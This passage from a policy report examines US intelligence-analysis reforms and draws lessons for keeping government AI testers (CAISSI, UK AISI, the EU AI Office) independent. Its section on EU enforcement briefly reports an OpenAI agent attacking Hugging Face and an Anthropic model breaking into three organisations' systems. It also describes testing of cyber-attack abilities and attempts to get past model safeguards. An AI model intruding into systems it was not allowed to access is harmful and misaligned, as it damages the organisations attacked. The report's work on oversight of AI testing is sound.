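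The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* required the DNI to assign a person or office to ensure that finished analysis was timely, objective, based on all available sources and "independent of political considerations". Another provision led to an ombudsman whom analysts could approach about biased or distorted work.

ODNI turned these duties into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. Its standards require analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say when a judgement has changed. Their work must also be relevant, clearly argued and accurate, with useful graphics.

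These standards don't require agencies to reach the same conclusion. The 2015 version even makes differences easier to see, because it ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. If one agency calls an event likely and another calls it unlikely, a reader can tell that they disagree and aren't just using words differently.

The standards could still make analysts' methods more alike. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) cites Josh Kerbel's objection that creative analysis often involves breaking rules. Zegart notes that standard forms and procedures make an organisation more reliable but tend to weed out ideas that don't fit them.

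The President's Daily Brief changed more directly. The CIA wrote this short morning document alone until 2005, when the DNI's office took charge and opened it to the other agencies. Fingar, who oversaw the change, says the aim was to turn a CIA product into one that belonged to all the agencies. More agencies could now reach the president, but they had to share a few pages and agree on the wording, or at least on how to describe their disagreement.

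### Fingar's account and Gentry's doubts

Fingar believes the reforms improved analysis, increased collaboration and restored policymakers' confidence. Fingar's evidence is mostly a list of what the office did and reactions from analysts, agencies and customers. President Bush told Fingar at the end of their terms that the office had restored the president's confidence in the agencies' analyses.

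Fingar acknowledges that mixed teams for difficult problems and a summer programme did not last long after his departure in 2008, and that efforts to involve outside experts achieved less than hoped. He also regretted that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint estimates, lost status when ODNI later gave some of its tasks to new managers. Christopher Kojm, who chaired the council from 2009 to 2014, welcomed that change. He wrote in *Change and Continuity* (2015) that the managers freed the council's officers from administrative work that had kept them from analysis.

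None of this directly measures the diversity of analysts' views. A president can come to trust analysis more because it has improved or because it contains fewer awkward disagreements.

ODNI's grades look more objective. Each year its evaluators randomly sample reports from across the agencies and score them from 0 to 3 on each standard. Two graders work separately, discuss their scores until they agree, and pass them to a third person for review. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs a similar process. Robert Cardillo, then its deputy director for analysis, wrote in *A Cultural Evolution* (2010) that both sets of scores showed steady improvement on most standards.

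The graders leave out one standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to judge, so a report can score well and still be wrong. A report can also earn a good mark for a fair-looking paragraph on alternatives even if every agency rejects the same alternatives for the same reasons. Riehle cites critics who worry about box-ticking and about how much scores vary between graders. Outsiders can't compare agencies' scores because Fingar's office chose to send Congress a single report combining them, to avoid invidious comparisons.

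The DoD Inspector General (2023) found that each of four military intelligence bodies had a programme for applying the standards, including the Army centre whose experts had misjudged Iraq's tubes. This shows that the standards had spread, but not that they would have prevented the mistake.

John Gentry, a former intelligence analyst, was much more sceptical than Fingar in his 2015 article "Has the ODNI Improved U.S. Intelligence Analysis?". According to The Intercept (2024), Gentry reported that superiors in the Obama years told analysts to avoid certain terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. He called the wider problem "politicization by omission", meaning analysts dropped subjects from regular reports because the results might displease their superiors.

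Omissions like these would leave no dissenting footnote and no wrong forecast, so ODNI's scores could easily miss them. But a collection of incidents doesn't show that such omissions became more common after 2004. Fingar has a stake in the reform's reputation, and Gentry's examples probably come from people with grievances.

It is also hard to know how much to credit the reform. James Marchio, a former senior evaluator in ODNI's standards office, argues in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that many of the measures dated from the early 1970s. Agencies were already evaluating finished reports, and they introduced formal devil's advocates after failing to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Many of these practices later disappeared, and agencies had to rediscover them after the Iraq failure. A central office may therefore have contributed more by sustaining good practices than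 by inventing them.

### Four later judgements

In a new estimate issued in November 2007, the agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, reversing their judgement of two years earlier. In a 2008 article published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, the first head of ODNI's standards office, presented the estimate as a product of the new standards.

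The estimate recorded disagreement. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire programme. The council, which Fingar chaired at the time, was the central body, but it did not impose its minority view on the other agencies. INR also expected Iran to need more time to produce enough uranium for a bomb than other agencies did.

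Thomas Joscelyn of The Weekly Standard counted this estimate as a failure. But international inspectors concluded in 2015 that Iran's organised weapons work had taken place mainly before the end of 2003, which broadly supports the estimate's central judgement. The better criticism is of its presentation, because the headline referred to a halted "nuclear weapons program" and left it to a footnote to explain that this excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was continuing.

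The search for Osama bin Laden produced wider disagreement. In the spring of 2011, officials gave odds from about 40% to 95% that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at about 60% and told President Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound. A team at the counterterrorism centre took a fresh look at the evidence and was more doubtful than the CIA's main analysts.

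Nobody forced these people to agree on a probability, but several of the widest differences were between colleagues at the CIA. The case shows that individuals could differ openly, but it is weaker evidence about whether agencies did. Bin Laden's presence also does not prove that 95% was the best estimate, since an event with a 60% chance happens more often than not.

Obama also had to know whether the estimates rested on separate evidence. Suppose the chance starts at 50%, and two analysts each raise it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they used independent evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both read the same file, the chance is still about 80%. In this case most people were reading the same file, so their estimates differed mainly because they interpreted it differently.

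The origin of COVID-19 has divided whole agencies for years. Most of their judgements came with low confidence, and this is how they were split:

| Date | Natural exposure to an animal | Laboratory-related incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the council | FBI and Energy Department | CIA and one other |
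| January 2025 | No announced change | FBI, Energy Department and CIA | One other, as far as is known |

The FBI and the Energy Department reached their conclusion for different reasons, which is good evidence of real diversity in analysis. ODNI published the division instead of seeking wording that every agency could accept. This is the clearest case against the claim that the reform produced uniformity. It can't show whether disagreement improved accuracy, because nobody has established the true answer.

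The last case involved political leaders. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed because it thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The main judgement undercut President Trump's stated reason for deporting alleged gang members under a 1798 law.

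Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, had asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. In May Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and its deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

Coordination had worked as intended. The council had collected the agencies' views, stated a majority judgement and printed the FBI's objection. The pressure came from political appointees who disliked the result. But the DNI's authority over the council let one official remove the people responsible, which made a central office an obvious target for that pressure.

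### What analysts reported about pressure

Analysts can come under political pressure even without a central office. In 2015 analysts at Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, complained that superiors were making reports on the war against Islamic State too optimistic. In ODNI's annual survey, 40% of respondents at Central Command said someone had tried to distort or suppress their work despite persuasive evidence, compared with an average of 13%, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The Pentagon's inspector general later found the most serious accusations largely unsupported, though many analysts clearly believed them.

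The pressure on analysts was inside one military command, and a central survey helped reveal it. A coordinator can therefore help protect disagreement among analysts, although it can also threaten it.

ODNI's 2022 survey contains some of the best public evidence for Posner's worry. Of the analysts who rated their experience with the President's Daily Brief, 36% found its observance of the standards mixed or unsatisfactory. Asked for the main reason, 24% of those dissatisfied analysts chose pressure to reach consensus, including the suppression of dissent or alternatives, which was more than chose any other reason. This group was about 9% of everyone who rated the brief, which is worrying but far from a general loss of independence. There is no comparable survey from when the CIA wrote the brief alone.

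Across all the agencies, 18% of respondents said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the previous year, but 83% said their organisation encouraged them to raise concerns about standards.

INR's results are especially interesting because it was right to dissent in 2002. According to ODNI, 4 of the bureau's 92 respondents (about 4%) reported attempts to distort or suppress their analysis in 2010. The share rose to 21% in 2017 (27 of 126) and was 11% in 2022, though ODNI changed the question's wording over these years, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable. In 2022, seven of the 12 people affected said the pressure came mainly from an intelligence officer at another agency, while only two named a part of ODNI.

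Two disputes since 2025 have made the disagreement worse. One concerns a CIA review, declassified in July 2025, of the 2016 assessment that Russia had interfered in the American election. The CIA's director blamed the agency heads of the time for a politically charged process, according to Wiggins (2025). The assessment's main author, now retired, denied that superiors had interfered in its findings on Russia and called the criticism a political move to placate Trump.

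The CIA's ombudsman also surveys analysts. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes The Atlantic's report that the number of analysts worried about political influence had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The CIA has not published the results, and The Atlantic relied on people who described them.

Officials can also misuse good standards to punish analysts for unwelcome conclusions. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that if leaders remove senior analysts and scrutinise unwelcome work more closely, other analysts will hedge, even when leaders can defend a particular step as enforcing analytic standards. One sign of this misuse would be reviewers examining only the reports that embarrass someone.

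### Whether judgements became more accurate

A few figures exist for accuracy, but they may not be comparable. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, began a review in 2003 of the agencies' long-term record. Lowenthal and Marks (2015) report in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?* that the review found the agencies had called events correctly about three times in four. In a declassified 2016 report described by Riehle, ODNI judged that 87% of the agencies' forecasts had "tested accurate".

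The 12-percentage-point difference doesn't show that accuracy improved, because ODNI classed 45% of all the judgements as unclear. If the 87% covers only the other 55%, then about 48 of every 100 judgements were right, 7 were wrong and 45 were unclear. The true accuracy across all the judgements could then be anywhere from 48%, if every unclear one was wrong, to 93%, if every unclear one was right. Kerr's 75% is well inside that range. The two reviews also covered different questions, and questions vary in difficulty. Forecasting that a dictator will stay in power next month, for example, is easier than forecasting a coup.

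The same ODNI report found that only about 56% of forecasts from the Office of Naval Intelligence were accurate when tested. Its analysts may have been worse at forecasting, or they may have taken on harder questions. Telling which would require scores for agencies that answered the same questions.

Accuracy scores also leave out forecasts that no one made. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions and found only three wrong. But it had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin and North Korea's invasion of the South. An AI institute could build a similarly good record without ever testing for the ability that later causes harm. Conversely, some good warnings look wrong afterwards because leaders acted on them.

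Better measurement is possible. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found very good calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing that result with earlier studies of other experts, because those experts had faced different questions. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reported that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether a reform had improved it.

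A forecasting contest offers some indirect evidence on collaboration. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, reports on 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. People did better in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons, so working together doesn't have to produce harmful conformity. But team members still gave their own probabilities, so they could hear a colleague's argument without having to endorse the conclusion. Unlike most intelligence analysts, they also knew that their forecasts would be scored.

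### How far Posner was right

The record doesn't support the prediction that a central director would stop agencies from recording dissent. The Iran, COVID-19 and Venezuela assessments all named or described the disagreements, two of them on subjects of intense political interest. But these are only the assessments that became public, and the complaints about the President's Daily Brief suggest that dissent was less likely to appear in short documents written for the president.

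Analysts also continued to have real differences in judgement, most clearly over COVID-19. Their methods probably became somewhat more alike, because they now follow the same standards and graders reward the same features, but nobody has published a measure of this. There isn't enough evidence to say whether accuracy rose or fell.

Posner could fairly answer that the prediction has never been properly tested, because it concerned strong central control and the DNI never had much. Even if disagreement survived under the DNI, it might disappear under a director with more control.

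There is also no comparison case, because every American intelligence agency came under the DNI at about the same time. Budgets were growing then, memories of Iraq were fresh, and, according to Fingar, more than half of all analysts had joined since September 2001. Any of these factors could also have affected how often analysts disagreed. Canada and Britain did not adopt the American law, but their systems are too different to show what would have happened in the United States without it.

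Standards written into law probably have some effect on analysts, since the agencies built training and annual reviews around them, though Lowenthal and Marks think they have none. In 2018, Marchio acknowledged in *Review of National Intelligence* that people inside and outside the agencies still questioned whether the effort was worthwhile. After more than a decade, ODNI had many grades but no good way to settle that question.

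AI testers can avoid this problem if they start early. A coordinator could introduce a joint review for cyber tests six months before introducing one for biological tests, and compare how often teams disagree in each field before and after. This comparison would be rough because the fields differ, but it would be better than none.

The coordinator should also have each team write down its finding, its probability and its main reason before it sees anyone else's. Suppose CAISSI puts the chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network at 20%, the NSA puts it at 70%, and after a meeting both say 60%. CAISSI may have learned something from the NSA's logs, or its staff may have given in to end the argument. If the coordinator keeps the estimates from before and after each meeting, and later tests show what the models can do, it can check whether meetings usually make the estimates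 more accurate or only reduce disagreement.

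## Keeping testers independent of regulators, military buyers and political leaders

Separate estimates are useful only if testers feel free to write down what they found. Suppose a team finds that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent. If the team's office can fine the developer, the developer may hesitate to give the team access to its next model. If the team's department has just bought the model for 100,000 staff, colleagues will hope to hear that it is safe. If the team reports to a politician who recently promised not to hold the industry back, someone may suggest waiting a month to disclose the finding.

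Conflicts of interest like these can affect a result even if nobody lies. A team that stops after ten attempts can easily miss a rare ability that fifty attempts would probably reveal. The team could then honestly write a reassuring report, and only an expert would notice that the testing had stopped early.

### Testing and enforcing in the same office

A developer that volunteers an unreleased model usually expects a private warning about any flaws and time to fix them. If the test results could also be used to justify a fine, its lawyers will advise it to hand over less. A regulator can demand the model instead, but the developer may then provide only what was demanded and not mention, for example, that the model performs much better with a particular tool.

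Britain and the European Union have made opposite choices about whether to give testers regulatory powers. UK AISI can't fine anyone or require developers to hand over models. It therefore depended on Anthropic's cooperation to test Claude Mythos Preview, which the general public couldn't use at the time. In April 2026, the institute reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts.

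The EU's AI Office can require developers to give it access to a model for evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online guide to that part of the AI Act, lists two grounds for an evaluation. Either the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying with the act, or the office is investigating a risk of large-scale harm, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. The office must first consult the board of member states. Its request for access must include the reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing.

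The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. It can set a minimum speed, which matters because a slow connection limits how many attempts testers can make. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the test questions are harder to collect. UK AISI has to negotiate for each of these.

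It is less clear whether the office can demand a model before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can. But according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts developers' own testing outside the office's authority. The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, which suggests that some of its powers begin before release. If the lawyers are right, the office will depend on developers' goodwill to see a model before release, as UK AISI does.

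One of the new rules may discourage that goodwill. By volunteering documents for a case against another developer, a company agrees that the other developer's outside lawyers and technical experts may be allowed to read them. The Commission can make exceptions, but a cautious company won't want to rely on getting one.

### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office sent no requests to some developers because it was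 already in close dialogue with them. This is a sensible way to reward cooperation, but it could also teach companies that being friendly gets them fewer questions.

The office's first difficult cases that summer were the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and a series of break-ins by one of Anthropic's models into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic each volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays. This is the clearest advantage of enforcement power so far, since UK AISI would have had to rely on the documents the companies volunteered.

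The Commission has talked about going further. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that month urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

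By early December the Commission had announced no compelled evaluation, so nobody yet knows whether compelled access produces a better test than voluntary access, or whether developers will respond by volunteering less. The first compelled test may be slow, because the unit responsible had 36 staff when its powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and a developer that has just lost a dispute over access is unlikely to help them draw out its model's full capabilities.

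In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates airlines and manufacturers. Congress made the board fully independent of the transport department in 1974, partly so that it could criticise the department. People suing for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, so companies have less to fear from helping its investigators. The AI Office could copy part of this by having one team run voluntary tests and requiring its enforcement team to request access separately, except in urgent danger.

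### When the tester's department is the customer

A department that has chosen a model, paid for it and trained its staff to use it won't welcome a bad test result. The same problem arose in weapons testing because the armed services were judging weapons they wanted to buy. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defence secretary but also sends results to Congress. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until the director has reported on it.

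The Pentagon separates the buyer of AI from the tester much less clearly. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office brings AI into military use, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a target of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a team drawn from several offices to assess the department's AI models, and puts the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge of that team.

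The department had to set up the team by June 2026, but it is unclear whether the team has started work. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common framework for judging models, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A model could therefore be in military use for more than a year before anyone assesses it under the framework. The team may be good at judging whether a model is reliable enough for a supply clerk or a pilot, since the military knows its own needs. But other agencies shouldn't treat its approval as evidence that the model is safe to release to the public.

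A military or intelligence tester may also want to use the capability it is supposed to warn about. The NSA protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a flaw in widely used software is both a danger and an opportunity for it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft only after someone stole the hacking tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

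In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Findings about AI models could go through a similar process. If the NSA discovers that a model is unusually good at breaking a certain kind of phone, officials from outside the agency should have a vote on whether to warn the manufacturer, and the decision should be made within a few days. The NSA did warn network operators about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found this autumn, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the companies already knew about the weaknesses and could have disclosed them.

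Civilian departments buy and promote AI too. In February 2025, Britain's science and technology ministry renamed UK AISI and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. In the EU, the AI Office's new scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, will work on both model testing and "innovation and adoption", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Neither arrangement is known to have changed a test result, but both put pressure on the testers.

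### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 a contract dispute showed how a buyer's interests can get mixed up with a security judgement. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop these limits, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

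Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that the Pentagon had made under a separate law.

Anthropic's models were no more dangerous after its talks with the Pentagon failed than before. But the defence secretary also oversees the NSA, which plays the central role in deciding which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations, oversees its AI office and is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. If the NSA later classes an Anthropic model as covered, or clears a rival's, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the decision is based on test results or on the department's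 dispute with the company.

Government testing continued despite the dispute. In May, NIST said CAISSI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated, so the institute had not cut Anthropic off. Axios reported that even the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos in April. CAISSI probably benefited from being in the Commerce Department, which had no military contract at stake. But the government also strongly wanted to know what Mythos could do, and might have kept testing it wherever the institute was housed. The case is modest evidence for keeping at least one tester outside the department that buys the most AI.

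### CAISSI and the White House

The Commerce Department doesn't protect CAISSI from politics, because the commerce secretary is a political appointee. In April 2026 the secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute, according to Reuters, citing The Information. Under the October plan, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

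The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or hold back findings to please the technology industry. The administration has a reason to prefer favorable findings. In September, Trump asked AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", and a report that a leading model was dangerous would suggest that self-policing had failed.

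Others argue that being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because CAISSI has only $10 million a year and no permanent director. A White House official can also get other agencies to respond. But the president had already requested more money for CAISSI in the 2027 budget, so an increase won't show that the new arrangement worked.

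There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but CAISSI no longer publishes its reports on models, so outsiders couldn't tell if someone had. The reports stopped before the October plan became public, so moving officials to the White House can't have caused the halt, though Kratsios and Cairncross may have been helping to manage the institute by then.

When an instruction comes through a formal reporting line, Congress can ask who gave it and when, but an official who only suggests by phone that a result "needs more context" leaves no record. CAISSI could address this at fairly low cost by logging every request from outside the testing team to change, delay or withhold a finding, and giving the log to Congress twice a year.

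### The case for an outside assessor

Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA's director responsible for the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the director also decides whether a model has crossed it, so nobody outside checks for errors. IAPS, a think tank, notes that the director must consult other officials but doesn't have to take their advice.

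Suppose the benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and a model scores 62. If the agency wants the model released quickly, it could set the threshold at 65. If it wants early access for its own hackers, it could choose 60. Either number might be defensible, and because the threshold is secret, few people could ask why the agency chose it. One easy precaution is to write the threshold down and deposit it with another agency before testing any model.

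As a stronger check, the federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit organisations that do long-term technical work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies with security-cleared staff would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services that outside assessors have examined.

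If the NSA needs 20 days with a model and an outside assessor needs another 15, they can't test it one after the other within the 30 days of access. They could work at the same time, but that requires a second cleared team and a second secure copy of the model. The federation accepts that its proposal adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

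An assessor could review the benchmark once a year, before any model arrives, to check whether the tasks resemble real attacks and whether the threshold makes sense. This would use none of the 30 days. The assessor could then repeat the test only for models that score close to the threshold.

The centres the proposal names are independent of developers, but they work for the Pentagon, a weakness the federation doesn't address. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does much of its work for the NSA. An assessor that hopes to renew a large contract may be reluctant to embarrass its sponsor. The Energy Department's national laboratories would be better placed, because most are also federally funded centres but have a different main sponsor.

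Secrecy limits what any assessor can achieve. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says the public can't find out what the evaluations conclude. An assessor with a security clearance would catch some mistakes, but the public would have to trust two secret bodies instead of one. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the assessor's name, the date of each review and whether the assessor agreed with the NSA.

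The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early. Without criteria, officials could reward a friendly company with weeks of access that its competitors don't have.

### Comparing the safeguards

Governments have several ways to protect testers, and each works better against some pressures than others.

| Safeguard | Conflict it mainly addresses | How officials could get round it |
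|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Political control | Dismiss the director anyway, or leave the post empty |
| Duty to publish | Political control, and buyers who want good news | Classify the result or keep delaying it |
| Recorded right of dissent | Political control and pressure from buyers | Ignore the dissent, or move the dissenter to other work |
| Outside second test | Buying, and an agency marking its own work | Pick a friendly assessor |
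| Separate budget | Buying, and regulation if testers and enforcers are also separate | Cut the budget |

A fixed term does not by itself protect a director from dismissal. Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term. A law can at least make dismissal more awkward by requiring the president to give Congress written reasons. It should also say who takes over when the post is vacant, since CAISSI has gone months without a permanent director. Renewable terms can also weaken independence. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve for 24 months and can be reappointed, according to the European Commission, so a member who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the Commission. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

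A testing institute should have to publish a list of every test it runs, as well as the results. Suppose it tests 40 models and finds a serious danger in 10. If officials withhold six of those 10 reports, the public will see 34 reports, four of which (12%) describe a serious danger. The true share is 25%. If the institute also has to list every test by date, readers will know that six reports are missing and can ask why. An official outside the institute's chain of command, such as an inspector general, should decide whether the need for secrecy justifies withholding a report.

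The right of dissent is easy to grant, and the State Department's analysts were able to put their dissent in writing before the Iraq war. The right is harder to use in a small institute. If there is only one virologist, everyone will know who wrote the dissent on a biology test. The institute should therefore send any dissent to everyone who receives the finding, including the congressional committees, so that a manager can't quietly drop it. It should also have to explain any change in the dissenter's duties over the following year.

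It is hard to find assessors for an outside second test who are both independent and competent. Before the European Commission appoints one, EU rules require it to consider any ownership, staff or resources the assessor shares with developers, and any contracts between them in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best private testers learned their skills by working for developers. The rules don't automatically exclude anyone because of such links, which is probably right for a field this small. The Commission should publish the links and, where it can, pair an assessor who knows the developer well with one who has never worked for it.

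A tester most needs a separate budget when its parent department also buys the systems it tests. The Pentagon's weapons testers kept their legal duties in 2025 but lost about half their posts, so Congress should protect an AI tester's money and staff numbers as well as its mandate. If an institute charged developers for tests, it would depend on them for money instead of on its parent department. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. A careful company has good reason to want a competent tester, but Congress should provide the money.

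None of these measures fully solves the regulator's problem, because the pressure comes from developers, who decide how much to share. A regulator can give its testers and enforcers separate teams and budgets, and tell developers in advance which findings will pass between them. It then has to keep that promise when a result is embarrassing but not dangerous.

CAISSI could start recording dissents and listing its tests now, if the White House and Commerce allowed it. A fixed term for its director and a protected budget would need an act of Congress. Dissents can stay inside the government, so it matters less whether CAISSI starts recording them before that law passes. But a director who published the list of tests against the White House's wishes would have no protection until it did.

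## Working with evaluators in other countries

A US president who dislikes a test result can dismiss the head of an American testing institute but not the head of a British one. So besides providing a second check, foreign testers can protect a finding from political pressure in the US. But they need access to the model, which the developer's home government may be able to block.

### What each side gains

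Even the United States gains from testing with other countries. UK AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, so an American official who needs a second team for a hard test may find one more easily there than in the US government. Smaller institutes can contribute knowledge that the large ones lack. Kenya's testers, for example, are well placed to judge whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English answers it in Kiswahili. Developers also benefit if several governments agree on a single set of requests to send them.

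The country that hosts the developers still has more leverage than others. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government can pressure them as their customer or restrict their exports. In June 2026, it placed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). UK AISI has no comparable power. The EU can demand a model, but lawyers disagree about whether it can do so before release.

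A host government has much less control over open models, since anyone can download one and test it for as long as they like. But a foreign institute that tests only open models may miss the most dangerous abilities, which often appear first in closed ones.

### Four ways to share the work

Institutes can cooperate in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test, with one plan and shared staff | Specialists learn from each other | The teams may make the same mistakes |
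| Divided labour, with each institute taking some hazards | Fewest tests | Nobody checks the result, and each country depends on the other |
| Acceptance of each other's results | Developers don't have to repeat a test | One institute's error spreads to every country that accepts it |
| Separate tests, with later comparison | A real second check | Costs the most, and the results may be hard to compare |

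If two institutes each need results on four hazards, testing separately takes eight tests and costs $1.4 million, at the earlier estimate of $175,000 a test. Dividing the hazards between them halves the cost, but then no second team can catch what the first misses. It is also risky if relations worsen, because a country that left biology to its partner for five years can't quickly hire a biology team when the partner stops sharing results.

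Chemical regulators have made mutual acceptance of test data work. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's laboratory safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules. Inspectors check the laboratories. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

AI institutes could copy that division between data and decisions for routine question sets. Doing so for difficult cyber tests would be premature, because there is no agreed method yet for ensuring that a team has drawn out everything a model can do. Running those tests separately and comparing the results later is worth the extra money.

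### The American and British tests of 2024

In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in which they promised to test models jointly and explore exchanging staff. Their institutes then tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December.

These tests were joint mainly in that the institutes planned them together and published one report on each model. Each institute ran its own tests. Both examined cyber, biological and software development abilities, and for Sonnet they also tried to get past the safeguards. They compared each new model with several that were already available.

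The American cyber test used 40 public hacking challenges. UK AISI used its own mix of public and private challenges, graded by difficulty. The table shows UK AISI's results at the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice".

| Model | American test | Best comparison model | British test | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

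The American institute found Sonnet slightly behind the best comparison model, while the British institute found it ahead. The results were reversed for o1. If a government had accepted only one partner's result, its impression of whether each model was an advance would have depended on which partner it chose.

Some of this difference is probably luck. In the American test, Sonnet was one challenge behind out of 40, and o1 was four ahead. The two sets of challenges also tested different skills, and each institute had built its own tools for the models. The institutes couldn't tell how much each factor mattered without running each other's challenges. They could have started to find out with little effort by exchanging ten challenges in each direction.

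### Later work on safeguards

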